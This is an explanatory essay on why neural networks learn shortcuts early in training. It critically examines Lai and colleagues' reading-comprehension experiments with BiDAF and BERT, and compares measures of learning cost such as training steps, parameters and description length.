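# Why neural networks learn shortcuts early, and why training for accuracy favours them

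## What a shortcut is and the argument for why it is learned first

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Shortcut learning occurs when the network learns a surface pattern that gives the right answer on most training examples, instead of the ability that the task's designers wanted to teach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from many fields, including image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and a pneumonia detector that relied on the metal tokens hospitals place in their X-ray images.

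A smaller example comes from reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given passage. The passage is about a periodical called Scholastic, and the question asks when it came out. To answer as intended, a model has to connect "come out" with "begun" and recognise that "Scholastic journal", "Scholastic magazine" and "one-page journal" all name the same publication. The answer, September 1876, is the only date in the passage, so a model that has learned only that "when" calls for a date will also get it right. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example and proposes an explanation of why models learn such shortcuts.

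*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014, so a model could answer by picking the date. Even if other sentences contained other dates, a model could still find the answer by matching words, because only one sentence in the passage shares much vocabulary with the question.

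A shortcut is a rule that uses partial evidence to get most training examples right but fails where the intended skill is needed. The intended skill is what the task is meant to teach, such as recognising a paraphrase. A shortcut example is a training or test example that the shortcut answers correctly, and a hard example is one that it gets wrong or cannot settle. The same question can produce a shortcut example or a hard one, depending on the passage. One question from Lai and colleagues is when Luther graduated. If the passage says only that he received his master's degree in 1506, the model can answer by picking the date. If the passage also says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501, there are two possible dates, and the model has to know that receiving a degree means graduating.

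A model may not use a shortcut that is present in its data. Lai and colleagues count a model as having learned shortcuts when it relies on them to answer most shortcut examples correctly and does worse on the hard ones. The second condition matters because a model with the intended skill would also get the shortcut examples right.

### Mistakes, memorisation and simple rules

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons, to sort rules by the tests they pass. In the training set, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right.

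| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | New pictures with the positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" wherever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Store each training picture with its answer | works | fails | fails |
| Go by position | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

The white-pixel rule is a mistake that training can correct, because it gives wrong answers during training. Going by position is a shortcut. It gives the right answers during training, so there is nothing to correct. The shortcut causes mistakes later, on pictures where position and shape point to different answers.

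Storing each picture is memorisation, which means fitting individual examples without learning a rule that covers new ones. The usual test of a model, on examples held back from the same collection, exposes memorisation but misses shortcuts. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) uses the word more broadly, calling shortcuts "heuristic memorization" and the storing of single examples "example-level memorization". Only the second is memorisation as defined above. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) points out that a network can combine the two, using a shortcut for most of the data and memorising the exceptions, and so reach zero training error without learning the intended skill.

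It is harder to separate a shortcut from a legitimate simple rule. For example, the last digit of a whole number is enough to tell whether the number is even. Checking only that digit is simple and ignores nearly all the evidence, but it isn't a shortcut because it never fails. A rule is a shortcut only if it fails in some cases that someone intended the model to handle.

The second requirement depends on what people intend the model to do. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, which is a correlation between the answer and a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The paper's running example uses photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the aim is to classify the birds by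 their own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify the same birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 explained spuriousness in causal terms, as statisticians would. In the rest, a correlation mostly counted as spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was one a human would not use, or did harm. Failure on new data was the most common criterion, used in 126 papers. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say which new data they mean, and that no rule can hold on all conceivable data. The objection is fair, so anyone explaining shortcut learning has to name the intended skill, and the examples that call for it, before looking at what the model does. Which rule is easier to learn and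 which rule the model learns are then questions of fact.

### How gradient training works

A training set pairs each input with its correct answer, the label. A loss function turns the distance between the model's output and the label into a number, and training tries to make the average of these numbers small. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness with the help of a ball. One puts the ball down, lets it roll a little, stops it, and repeats. The ball's position stands for the weights and its height for the average loss, J. The gradient is the list of slopes of J, one for each weight, and a training step changes each weight θ as follows:

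θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

The learning rate ε controls the size of the step. If ε is small enough, the step lowers the loss by roughly ε times the squared length of the gradient. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, because computing the gradient over the whole training set would take too long.

Each step uses only the slope at the ball's current position, so it can't compare the valley the ball is rolling into with a deeper one beyond flat ground. Hanada's example of a bad valley is the rule "snow means dog", which a model might learn from several pictures of huskies in winter. Random batches can help the model escape, because that valley disappears whenever a batch contains none of those pictures. They help little against a shortcut that covers most of the training set, because almost every batch will contain examples that support it.

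Accuracy cannot serve as the loss. A tiny change in the weights hardly ever turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent makes no progress, as Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier*. Practitioners use a smoother substitute. For neural networks, this is usually cross-entropy loss, which Cho (2025) describes in *Machine Learning* as more or less the standard. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 11.5 for 0.00001, and only 0.01 for 0.99.

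Grosse shows that when there are two possible answers, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's score is the difference between the model's probability and the label. This slope determines how strongly an example pushes the score. An example whose correct answer has probability 0.5 pushes with strength 0.5, and one at 0.99 pushes with strength 0.01. The push shrinks as the model becomes surer of the correct answer but never quite reaches zero, whereas under the perceptron loss, which dates from the 1950s, an example that the model already answers correctly gives no push at all.

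In the bird example, the model receives photographs and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Training checks the model's answers only against the labels, so a correct answer based on the water lowers the loss exactly as much as an equally confident one based on the bird. This kind of training rewards only accuracy on the training set, using the loss as a substitute measure.

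### The argument and what would refute it

That indifference explains why a model may learn a shortcut, but not why it would learn the shortcut rather than the intended skill, since both produce right answers and the skill produces more of them. Lai and colleagues explain this with an argument based on three premises.

1. The shortcut costs less to learn than the intended skill.
2. Gradient training fits the cheaper rule first.
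3. The shortcut then answers most of the training examples, and the few left unsolved press too weakly on the weights to produce the intended skill.

Therefore the model keeps the shortcut.

Lai and colleagues present the order of learning as a hypothesis and are more tentative still about the last step, writing that the remaining questions "may not motivate" a model to find more sophisticated solutions. Their caution is warranted because the premises support different conclusions. Premises 1 and 2 establish only the order of learning, so if they are true and premise 3 is false, a model passes through the shortcut on its way to the skill. If only premise 3 is true, a model may get stuck with whatever adequate rule it learns first, and being easy to learn is just one reason a rule might come first.

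Testing premise 1 requires a measure of how difficult a rule is to learn, such as the number of training steps, parameters (the weights), examples or bits needed. The measure has to be independent of which rule a model learns first when both are available. If "easier" only meant "learned earlier", premise 2 would be true by definition and would explain nothing. One independent method is to train a model on shortcut examples alone, train an identical one on hard examples alone, and compare what each needs. The premise is false for any task where the intended skill is at least as easy to learn as the shortcut. If models still take the shortcut on such a task, something other than ease of learning must be responsible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that this happens with some datasets and mentions noise as one possible cause: if the relevant features are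 noisier than the spurious ones, the shortcut may predict the training labels better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call how reliably a feature indicates the label its predictivity, and how easily a model can extract and use it its availability. Premise 1 is about availability, so it gains no support from cases where models take a shortcut because of its predictivity.

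Premise 2 links a rule's simplicity to how early gradient descent learns it. But even if a rule needs few weights, the loss may not slope down towards it from the point where training begins. It would count against the premise if a model trained on a mixture of shortcut and hard examples improved on both equally early, even though the shortcut was simpler by an independent measure. If methods that fit the same data without gradients found the shortcut equally often, the premise would still hold, but it would be less interesting because the cause would lie in the data or the network's design rather than in gradient descent.

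Premise 3 is the easiest to overstate. Geirhos and colleagues assert something close to it when they write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also note a parallel in animal learning, the blocking effect: an animal that already associates a flash of light with food sometimes fails to learn a second, equally good cue. But the formula for the push complicates the picture. Take a hundred examples with two possible answers each, ninety of them shortcut examples and ten hard, and a model that begins at probability 0.5 on all of them. The average push is 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised the ninety to 0.99 and left the ten where they were, the average is about 0.06, so learning slows down a great deal. Yet the ten hard examples now supply about 85 per cent of the push that is left. (This counts only sizes; pushes on the weights can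 also point in different directions and partly cancel.)

So the solved examples do not outweigh the unsolved ones, at least not in this simple sense. For premise 3 to hold, ten examples must give too little consistent direction to build a skill that is hard to learn, or training must find an easier way to fit them. Models that acquired the intended skill from a small share of hard examples, given enough further training, would refute the premise. It would also be in doubt if the hard examples gave a strong and steady training signal but the skill still failed to appear, because a weak signal could not then be the reason.

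Memorisation is an easier way to reduce the remaining loss, and it offers an alternative explanation to premise 3. A model that uses the shortcut on ninety examples and stores the answers to the other ten has almost no loss left to reduce, and it will fail on new hard examples just as the argument predicts. Accuracy on the hard training examples can distinguish the two explanations. If the signal was too weak, the model should still get these examples wrong, whereas a model that memorised them will get them right and fail only on new hard examples.

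## The reading comprehension experiments that set out the argument

When Lai and colleagues published their experiments in August 2021, reading comprehension seemed nearly solved, judging by the usual measure. The best score on the original SQuAD had risen from 67.75 to above the human score of 91.22 in the two years to September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). But other researchers had found that models could answer many of the questions without reading the whole question or the whole passage. Lai and colleagues wanted to know why training produces such models.

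No existing collection of questions marked which ones a shortcut could answer, so Lai and colleagues made two from SQuAD. Each question in them has a shortcut version and a hard version, which differ as little as possible. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had paid workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia and mark each answer in the text. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the web page. Even so, Lai and colleagues judge that matching words within a single sentence is enough to answer most SQuAD questions.

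All the scores below are F1 scores, which measure how far the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Precision, p, is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and recall, r, is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If the correct answer is "September 1876" and the model gives "begun in September 1876", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. SQuAD's scoring ignores punctuation and articles, uses the best match when a question has several accepted answers, and averages over all questions. Because F1 gives partial credit, a score of 69% does not mean the model got exactly 69 questions in 100 right.

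### Two versions of each question

The first dataset, QWM-Para, is about question-word matching: answering "who" with a person, "when" with a time and "where" with a place. Sugawara and colleagues had studied this shortcut by giving systems only the first few words of each question. Lai and colleagues kept the SQuAD questions that begin with one of these three words, and dropped any whose answer sentence contained a second candidate of the right type. They paraphrased each question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They discarded the question if more than a quarter of the paraphrase's words, excluding common ones such as "the", still appeared in the answer sentence.

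In their example, the passage reports that Forbes Magazine rated Beyonce as the most powerful female musician, and that she released an album with Lisa. The paraphrased question is "Who was named the most influential music girl?" In the hard version, the passage names two people, so the model has to connect "most influential music girl" with "most powerful female musician". For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentence about Lisa, which leaves only one person to choose.

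The second dataset, SpM-Para, is about simple matching, which means taking the answer from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The question stays the same and the passage changes. In the hard version, the passage contains a paraphrase of the answer sentence instead of the original, such as "Forbes Magazine named Beyonce as the most influential music creator". In the shortcut version, the passage contains both, so the model can use either. Lai and colleagues also shuffled the sentences so that the model couldn't use their order to find the answer.

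| | QWM-Para | SpM-Para |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Pick the only person, time or place | Pick from the sentence that repeats the question's words |
| How the shortcut version differs from the hard one | Sentences with rival answers are gone | The original answer sentence is still there |
| Training pairs | 6,306 | 7,562 |
| Test pairs | 766 | 952 |

To check the quality of the questions, the researchers read 20 pairs from each training set, 80 questions in all, and found four that faulty paraphrases had made unanswerable. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions. Only 36 of the 40 hard questions were answerable, so all four spoiled questions were hard ones. Of those 36, 30 required the model to recognise a paraphrase, as the hard questions were meant to do. The sample is small, but unanswerable questions that occur only among the hard ones can make recognising paraphrases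 look more difficult than it is.

### Replacing hard questions with shortcut questions

In the first experiment, Lai and colleagues raised the share of shortcut questions in training from 0% to 90% in steps of ten points. They trained two models, BiDAF and BERT, on each mixture and scored them separately on hard and shortcut test questions, averaging five runs. BiDAF has about 5 million weights. It starts with ready-made word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) and learns the rest from the questions. BERT has 110 million weights and has already learned a good deal about language by filling in missing words in a large body of text.

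BiDAF scored 69% on the hard questions of QWM-Para when trained only on hard questions, and 55% when 90% of its training questions were shortcut ones. Its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. On the question about Luther's graduation, BiDAF picked 1506, the year he received his degree, after training on hard questions alone. Once shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training set, it still searched for a date but no longer matched receiving the degree with graduating. BERT's score on QWM-Para's hard questions fell too, as did both models' scores on SpM-Para's.

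The fall from 69% to 55% is more serious than it looks, because guessing earns a lot on these questions. A model that picks at random between two names is right half the time. If every hard passage had exactly one rival answer, BiDAF's lead over guessing would have shrunk from 19 points to 5. (Lai and colleagues do not report how many rivals the passages contain.)

They conclude that a high proportion of shortcut questions hinders the model from learning to recognise paraphrases. But the training set always has the same size, so each added shortcut question replaces a hard one. BiDAF trains on 6,306 hard questions when the proportion of shortcut questions is 0%, and on about 630 when it is 90%. It might do worse at 90% simply because it has a tenth as many hard questions to learn from, whatever the rest of the training set contains.

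Neither the paper nor its appendices include a control model trained only on those 630 hard questions. A score above 55% for that model would mean the shortcut questions did harm, and a score below 55% would mean they helped.

In *Simple and Effective Semi-Supervised Question Answering*, Dhingra, Pruthi and Rajagopal (2018) trained a close relative of BiDAF on small samples of ordinary SQuAD questions. It scored 19% with 454 questions, 48% with five times as many and 56% with ten times as many. On these figures, BiDAF would score well below 55% if trained on the 630 hard questions alone, so the shortcut questions probably helped. The comparison is rough because many ordinary SQuAD questions have answers that are harder to pick out than a name or a date. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a simple statistical model that scored 72% when the answer was a date but only 34% when it was a clause.

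Still, shortcut questions could help, because they teach the model to look for a person when the question begins with "who", which is useful for the hard version too. Dhingra and colleagues found a similar benefit from artificial questions made by blanking out phrases in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Their model scored 19% when trained on only 454 real questions, and 50% when it was trained on the artificial questions first.

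BERT seems to have lost less than BiDAF on QWM-Para. Judging by the scale of the published graph, its average score never fell below about 75%, well above the score expected from guessing between two names. So BERT could usually tell rival answers apart after training on about 630 hard questions mixed with nine times as many shortcut ones. For comparison, Ram, Kirstain and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection*, trained RoBERTa, an improved BERT of the same size, on ordinary SQuAD questions alone. It scored 67% with 512 questions and 74% with 1,024. This comparison shows no sign that the shortcut questions kept BERT from learning the skill, though again the questions are not the same.

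BiDAF and BERT are old models, but newer models can also rely on shortcuts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), models trained on written-out reasoning steps often kept following a planted shortcut after it stopped giving the right answer.

### A variant that prevents guessing

Even when trained only on hard questions, both models did much better on the shortcut questions of QWM-Para than on the hard ones. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the names of the right type, which succeeds more often when there is only one. They therefore built a variant, QWM/subs-Para, which removes the sentences with rival answers from both versions of the passage and replaces the original names with substitutes. In the shortcut version, the substitute is of the same type, so Beyonce becomes Bella. In the hard version, the type is random, so the passage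 may have Forbes Magazine rating America as the most powerful female musician, and the word "who" doesn't help a model find the answer.

After training on hard questions alone, both models did about equally well on the two versions. A gap appeared as the share of shortcut questions in training rose. This is the paper's best evidence that the training mixture affects which rule a model uses, because competing answers left in the hard passages can no longer explain the gap.

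However, the variant keeps the total number of training questions fixed, so it does not supply the missing control. It also changes what counts as a hard question. If persons, times and places are equally likely as substitutes, the question word points to the wrong type of answer about two times in three. This puts a model that expects a person after "who" at a disadvantage, although any competent reader would expect the same. Judging by the graph's scale, BERT's average scores were still all above roughly 84%, even after training on 90% shortcut questions.

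### Measuring the cost of each version

Both models still did much better on shortcut questions than on hard ones when trained on equal numbers of each. Lai and colleagues suggested that the shortcut takes fewer computational resources to learn, which is premise 1 of the argument. To test this, they trained BERT on only shortcut questions or only hard questions and measured how well it fitted its training questions. BERT learned either full set within one or two passes, too quickly for a clear comparison, so they used a random sample of 1,000 pairs.

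On QWM-Para, BERT reached 90% F1 after 250 steps when trained on the shortcut questions and after 350 when trained on the hard ones. At the paper's batch size of six, that is about one and a half passes through the sample for the shortcut questions and just over two for the hard ones. BERT also learned the shortcut questions faster on SpM-Para.

They also wanted to compare models of different sizes, but training several versions of BERT from scratch would have cost too much, so they masked part of its output instead. BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers for each word, one from each hidden unit, and masking a unit stops its number from reaching the part of the model that picks the answer. To reach 91% after 400 steps, BERT needed 96 units on the shortcut questions and 384 on the hard ones. Each setting was double the one before, so the true threshold lies between 48 and 96 units for the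 shortcut questions and between 192 and 384 for the hard ones. The hard questions may therefore need anywhere from two to eight times as many units.

One question asks where the president of Brazil lives. The answer is the Palácio da Alvorada, which the passage calls the presidential residence. BERT answered the shortcut version correctly with 48 units. On the hard version, where the passage also mentions the Monumental Axis, BERT chose the wrong place until it could use all its units.

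Masking output units leaves most of the model's weights in use. In the usual design, which Ram and colleagues describe, the part that picks the answer consists of two learned lists of weights, one for finding where the answer starts and one for where it ends. Each list has 768 weights, so masking all but 96 units leaves 192 of the 1,536 in use, but the layers that relate the question to the passage still have nearly all of BERT's 110 million weights. The test therefore measures how much of the output BERT needs to convey its answer, and gives little information about how many weights it needs to work the answer out.

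The 400-step limit also makes it hard to separate the effect of output size from the effect of learning speed. With every unit available, BERT reached 90% after 250 steps on the shortcut questions and 350 on the hard ones. If masking slows learning, BERT will miss the target on the hard questions first, even if the smaller output would have been enough given more time.

Both measurements show that the shortcut version is easier to fit, but not that BERT fits it by using the shortcut. Deleting the rival answers makes a passage easier for any strategy, because a model that recognises the paraphrase has fewer names to confuse and a model that guesses has fewer wrong answers to pick. In SpM-Para, the shortcut passage also contains the answer twice, and the training procedure gives credit for either place. Faulty paraphrases make the hard version harder to fit. If a tenth of its questions have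 no valid answer, as in the hand-checked sample, BERT has to get almost all the others right to reach 90%, unless it guesses or memorises some answers. Repeating the test on QWM/subs-Para would have removed the difference in rival answers, but Lai and colleagues used that variant only for the mixing and timing experiments.

In QWM-Para, premise 1 is also close to true by construction. The natural way to answer a hard "who" question is to look for a person and then use the paraphrase to choose between the candidates. If the intended skill includes the shortcut in this way, it can hardly be cheaper to learn. (Later work, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), compares reading shortcuts with one another.)

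### Which version the models learn first

In the third experiment, Lai and colleagues again used mixed training sets, with either 10% or 90% shortcut questions, and tested the models repeatedly during training. They took the gap between the scores on shortcut and hard test questions as a sign of how much a model relied on the shortcut.

In all eight combinations of model, dataset and mixture, scores rose first on shortcut questions, and the gap opened quickly. This happened even when 90% of the training questions were hard, so the early lead does not depend on shortcut questions being in the majority. For example, one question in SpM-Para asks why certain defections occur, and the paraphrased passage describes what causes "these errors". With 10% shortcut questions in training, BERT answered the shortcut version correctly after 380 steps but the hard version only after 630.

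The result fits premise 2, that gradient training learns the simpler rule first. But in QWM-Para, looking for a name of the right type also improves the model's chances on hard questions, so nearly every training example reinforces that rule, whatever the mixture. The model may learn it first partly because it helps so often. An early gap would also appear if the model were learning a single skill and mastered the easier passages sooner.

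What happens after the gap has opened matters more for premise 3, the claim that too little training signal remains to produce the harder skill. Lai and colleagues describe the later course of the gap as follows:

| Model and dataset | 10% shortcut questions | 90% shortcut questions |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, QWM-Para | narrows slightly | almost unchanged |
| BiDAF, SpM-Para | narrows slightly | almost unchanged |
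| BERT, QWM-Para | narrows slightly | narrows slightly |
| BERT, SpM-Para | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |

BiDAF follows the predicted pattern. On QWM-Para with 10% shortcut questions, its gap peaked at 27 points and then fell to 24, while its score on hard questions climbed above 60%. With 90% shortcut questions, its score on them rose rapidly for about 300 steps and then stayed near 85%, while its score on hard questions hardly changed. BERT does not follow the pattern, since its gap narrowed with both mixtures on QWM-Para but with neither on SpM-Para.

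Even the BiDAF results on SpM-Para are hard to interpret. The scales of the graphs suggest that BiDAF's F1 never rose much above 50%, including on shortcut questions. It is therefore doubtful that BiDAF learned the shortcut here in Lai and colleagues' sense, which requires a model to answer most shortcut questions correctly.

The graphs also stop before training ends. The one for BERT on QWM-Para covers 500 steps, or 3,000 questions at six per step, which is less than half of the first of three passes through the training set. In the 90% mixture, BERT would have seen only about 300 hard questions by then, each once. For BiDAF on the same dataset, the graph covers nearly five passes out of fifteen. These curves are good evidence about the order of learning, but they don't show whether the models would have learned the hard skill later.

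### The explanation the experiments did not test

Lai and colleagues use premise 3 to explain the lasting gap at 90%, and introduce it with the words "we guess". They are less cautious in their abstract, where they report as a finding that high proportions of shortcut questions hinder models from exploring harder skills late in training.

None of the three experiments measures the training signal from unsolved questions. Lai and colleagues also do not report how the models did on the hard questions in the mixed training sets. The mixing and timing experiments score the models only on test questions. The cost experiment scores BERT on its training questions, but it does not mix the two versions.

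So the models may have solved the hard training questions, and the experiments cannot rule out memorisation as the cause of the low scores on new ones. By the end of training, BiDAF had gone through about 630 hard questions fifteen times. Models can memorise answers from SQuAD. The statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 91.7% on its training questions and 51.0% on new ones.

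## What it means for a shortcut to be cheaper to learn

Lai and colleagues found that BERT needed fewer training steps and fewer output units to learn the shortcut questions than the hard ones. In other experiments, which of two rules takes less to learn depends on the measure, so it matters which measure premise 1 uses.

### Steps, parameters and examples

The number of training steps, or updates, a model needs to reach a chosen score is the measure closest to premise 2, which is about what gradient training fits first. This number changes with the learning rate, the batch size and the chosen score. It also leaves out how much data the model saw. For example, three hundred steps can be one pass through a large dataset or thirty passes through a small one.

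A harder skill might seem to need more parameters, but the count can be tiny. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers. Together these take up 26 bytes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out how the method works. Each weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adds an update to it:

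ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W, and the matrices P are random and fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the numbers v.

Most of the arithmetic skill must already have been in the frozen weights, so the 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, measure only what it took to bring that skill out. The size of the update needed also depends on the training method. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The parameter count also leaves out the search for the right values, which may take many steps and examples even when there are few values to find.

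Another measure is the number of labelled examples a model needs to reach a given score. This counts every example equally, however wrong the model was on it. Two models may both reach 90% after 1,000 examples, even if one had been at 85% since the 100th and the other was still guessing at the 900th. These two models would have different description lengths.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs, including the bits needed to describe the model that predicts them. The usual way to estimate it is prequential coding. A sender has the inputs and labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. Both start with the same untrained model and use the same training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The untrained model doesn't help with the first block, so each label takes one bit if there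 are two possible labels. Sender and receiver then train on that block, which gives them identical models, and the sender uses the model to compress the next block. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. They then retrain from scratch on everything sent so far and repeat the process for the next block.

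Suppose a shortcut is enough to answer one set of 80 questions, while another set requires the intended skill. Each question has two possible answers. For simplicity, assume the model gives the same probability to every correct answer within a set.

| Questions | Probability, shortcut set | Bits | Probability, skill set | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
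| 21–40 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| Total | | 13.6 | | 40.8 |

Guessing would cost 80 bits for either set. The shortcut set is cheaper because the model makes good predictions after only ten examples.

The total combines the bits needed to learn the rule with the bits the labels would still need under the final model, trained on all the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by subtracting the second from the total. If the final model for the skill set gives every correct answer a probability of 0.95, the labels need 5.9 bits under that model, and the other 34.9 bits are what it took to learn the rule. The separation matters for shortcuts because a rule can be quick to learn and often wrong. Such a rule takes few bits to learn but keeps adding bits with every new example, however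 long the model trains. Marty and colleagues call a rule simple if a model learns it from few examples.

*Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) notes that prequential coding gives only an upper limit on the shortest description length. The result also depends on the learning algorithm, so the paper compares only lengths obtained with the same algorithm. The limit can be well above the shortest length. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell whether the first number in a list equals the last. The description length for 200,000 labels was 398 kilobits (thousands of bits), while guessing would have taken only 200. Networks trained on the small early blocks had overfitted, so they did worse than chance on the blocks that followed. Detecting whether the list contained the number 2 took only 0.37 kilobits.

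Description length also leaves out training time, because the sender and receiver can train for as long as they like on each block without adding any bits.

### Which reading shortcuts are cheapest

The first test in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* covers questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage, taken from SQuAD and a similar collection, NaturalQuestions. Three shortcuts are available:

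- take the answer from the first sentence;
- take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question;
- pick the only name, date or other entity of the right type.

The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that could be answered with any of the three shortcuts, so the training data favoured none of them. They then tested the models on questions that could be answered with only one of the shortcuts.

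Both models scored highest on questions where only the first-sentence rule gives the right answer, on both datasets and throughout training. Their scores on these questions rose sharply in the first several hundred steps. But they had not learned only this rule, because they also scored higher on questions where one of the other two shortcuts works than on questions where none of the three does.

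The second test uses multiple-choice questions from RACE, a collection of English exam questions, and ReClor, which tests logical reasoning. One shortcut is a single word that appears in correct options more often than expected by chance ("and" in RACE, "a" in ReClor). The other is lexical overlap, choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question. By the end of training, both models relied more on the single word than on overlap.

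The researchers then computed description lengths, in kilobits, on sets of questions that only one of the shortcuts answers:

| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
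| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The figures grow with the number of questions, so they are comparable only within a dataset. For multiple choice, they can also be compared with guessing, which takes two bits per question when there are four options, or 6 kilobits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needs 0.52 kilobits when the shortcut is the single word and 4.16 when it is lexical overlap. For ReClor's 300 questions, guessing would take 0.6 kilobits and BERT needs 0.55 with lexical overlap, so it learned almost nothing from that shortcut.

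The shortcuts that the models preferred usually have the shortest descriptions. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, which relied more on the first-sentence rule even though word matching has a shorter description. The lengths may also not be directly comparable, because each comes from a different set of questions, and one set may be easier than another for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Marty and colleagues avoid this problem in their own experiments on images of digits by randomly shuffling every feature except the one being measured, so that nothing else can predict the label.

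*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* also looks for an explanation in the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the model's weights. For each shortcut, the researchers trained a model on questions that only this shortcut answers. They then shifted its weights in two random directions and measured the loss on questions that every shortcut answers. Around the models that used the preferred shortcuts, the loss was lower and stayed low over a wider area. Training might be more likely to find such a wide, deep region and stay in it. But two random directions show very little of a space with over 100 million dimensions, and the flatness and depth of these regions only roughly matched the order of preference.

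### A shortcut that comes first and loses later

On the multiple-choice questions, both models did better early in training where only lexical overlap works than where only the single word works. Later the order reversed. The paper suggests that a model needs hundreds of steps to learn that "and" goes with correct options in a particular dataset. Repeated words may be easier to detect from the start, because BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, a type of network that compares each word with all the others.

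This result fits poorly with premise 2. On RACE, the single word took one eighth as many bits, but BERT still learned it second. A likely reason is that description length depends on how many examples the model needs and ignores how long it trains on them. A rule that takes few examples but many training steps therefore has a short description length, even though the model learns it slowly.

So if "cheaper" means fewer bits, gradient training did not fit the cheaper rule first here. If it means fewer steps, premise 2 may still hold, provided that lexical overlap also takes fewer steps when a model learns it alone, which the paper does not test. But the argument also requires the models to end up relying on the rule they learned first, and here they relied on a different one.

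### How many hard examples it takes to counter a shortcut

Lovering and colleagues found that, as one would expect, the easier a shortcut is to learn, the more counterexamples a model needs before it stops relying on it. They trained language models such as BERT and T5 to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In the training data, a surface feature, such as the presence of a negation word, went together with correct grammar. They then added ungrammatical sentences that also had the surface feature, at rates from 0.1% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which a model's judgements were almost perfect.

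Across 20 pairs of features, this rate was lower when the grammatical feature was easier to learn relative to the surface feature, as measured by the ratio of their description lengths. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When the grammatical feature was easier to learn than the surface feature, models used it even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

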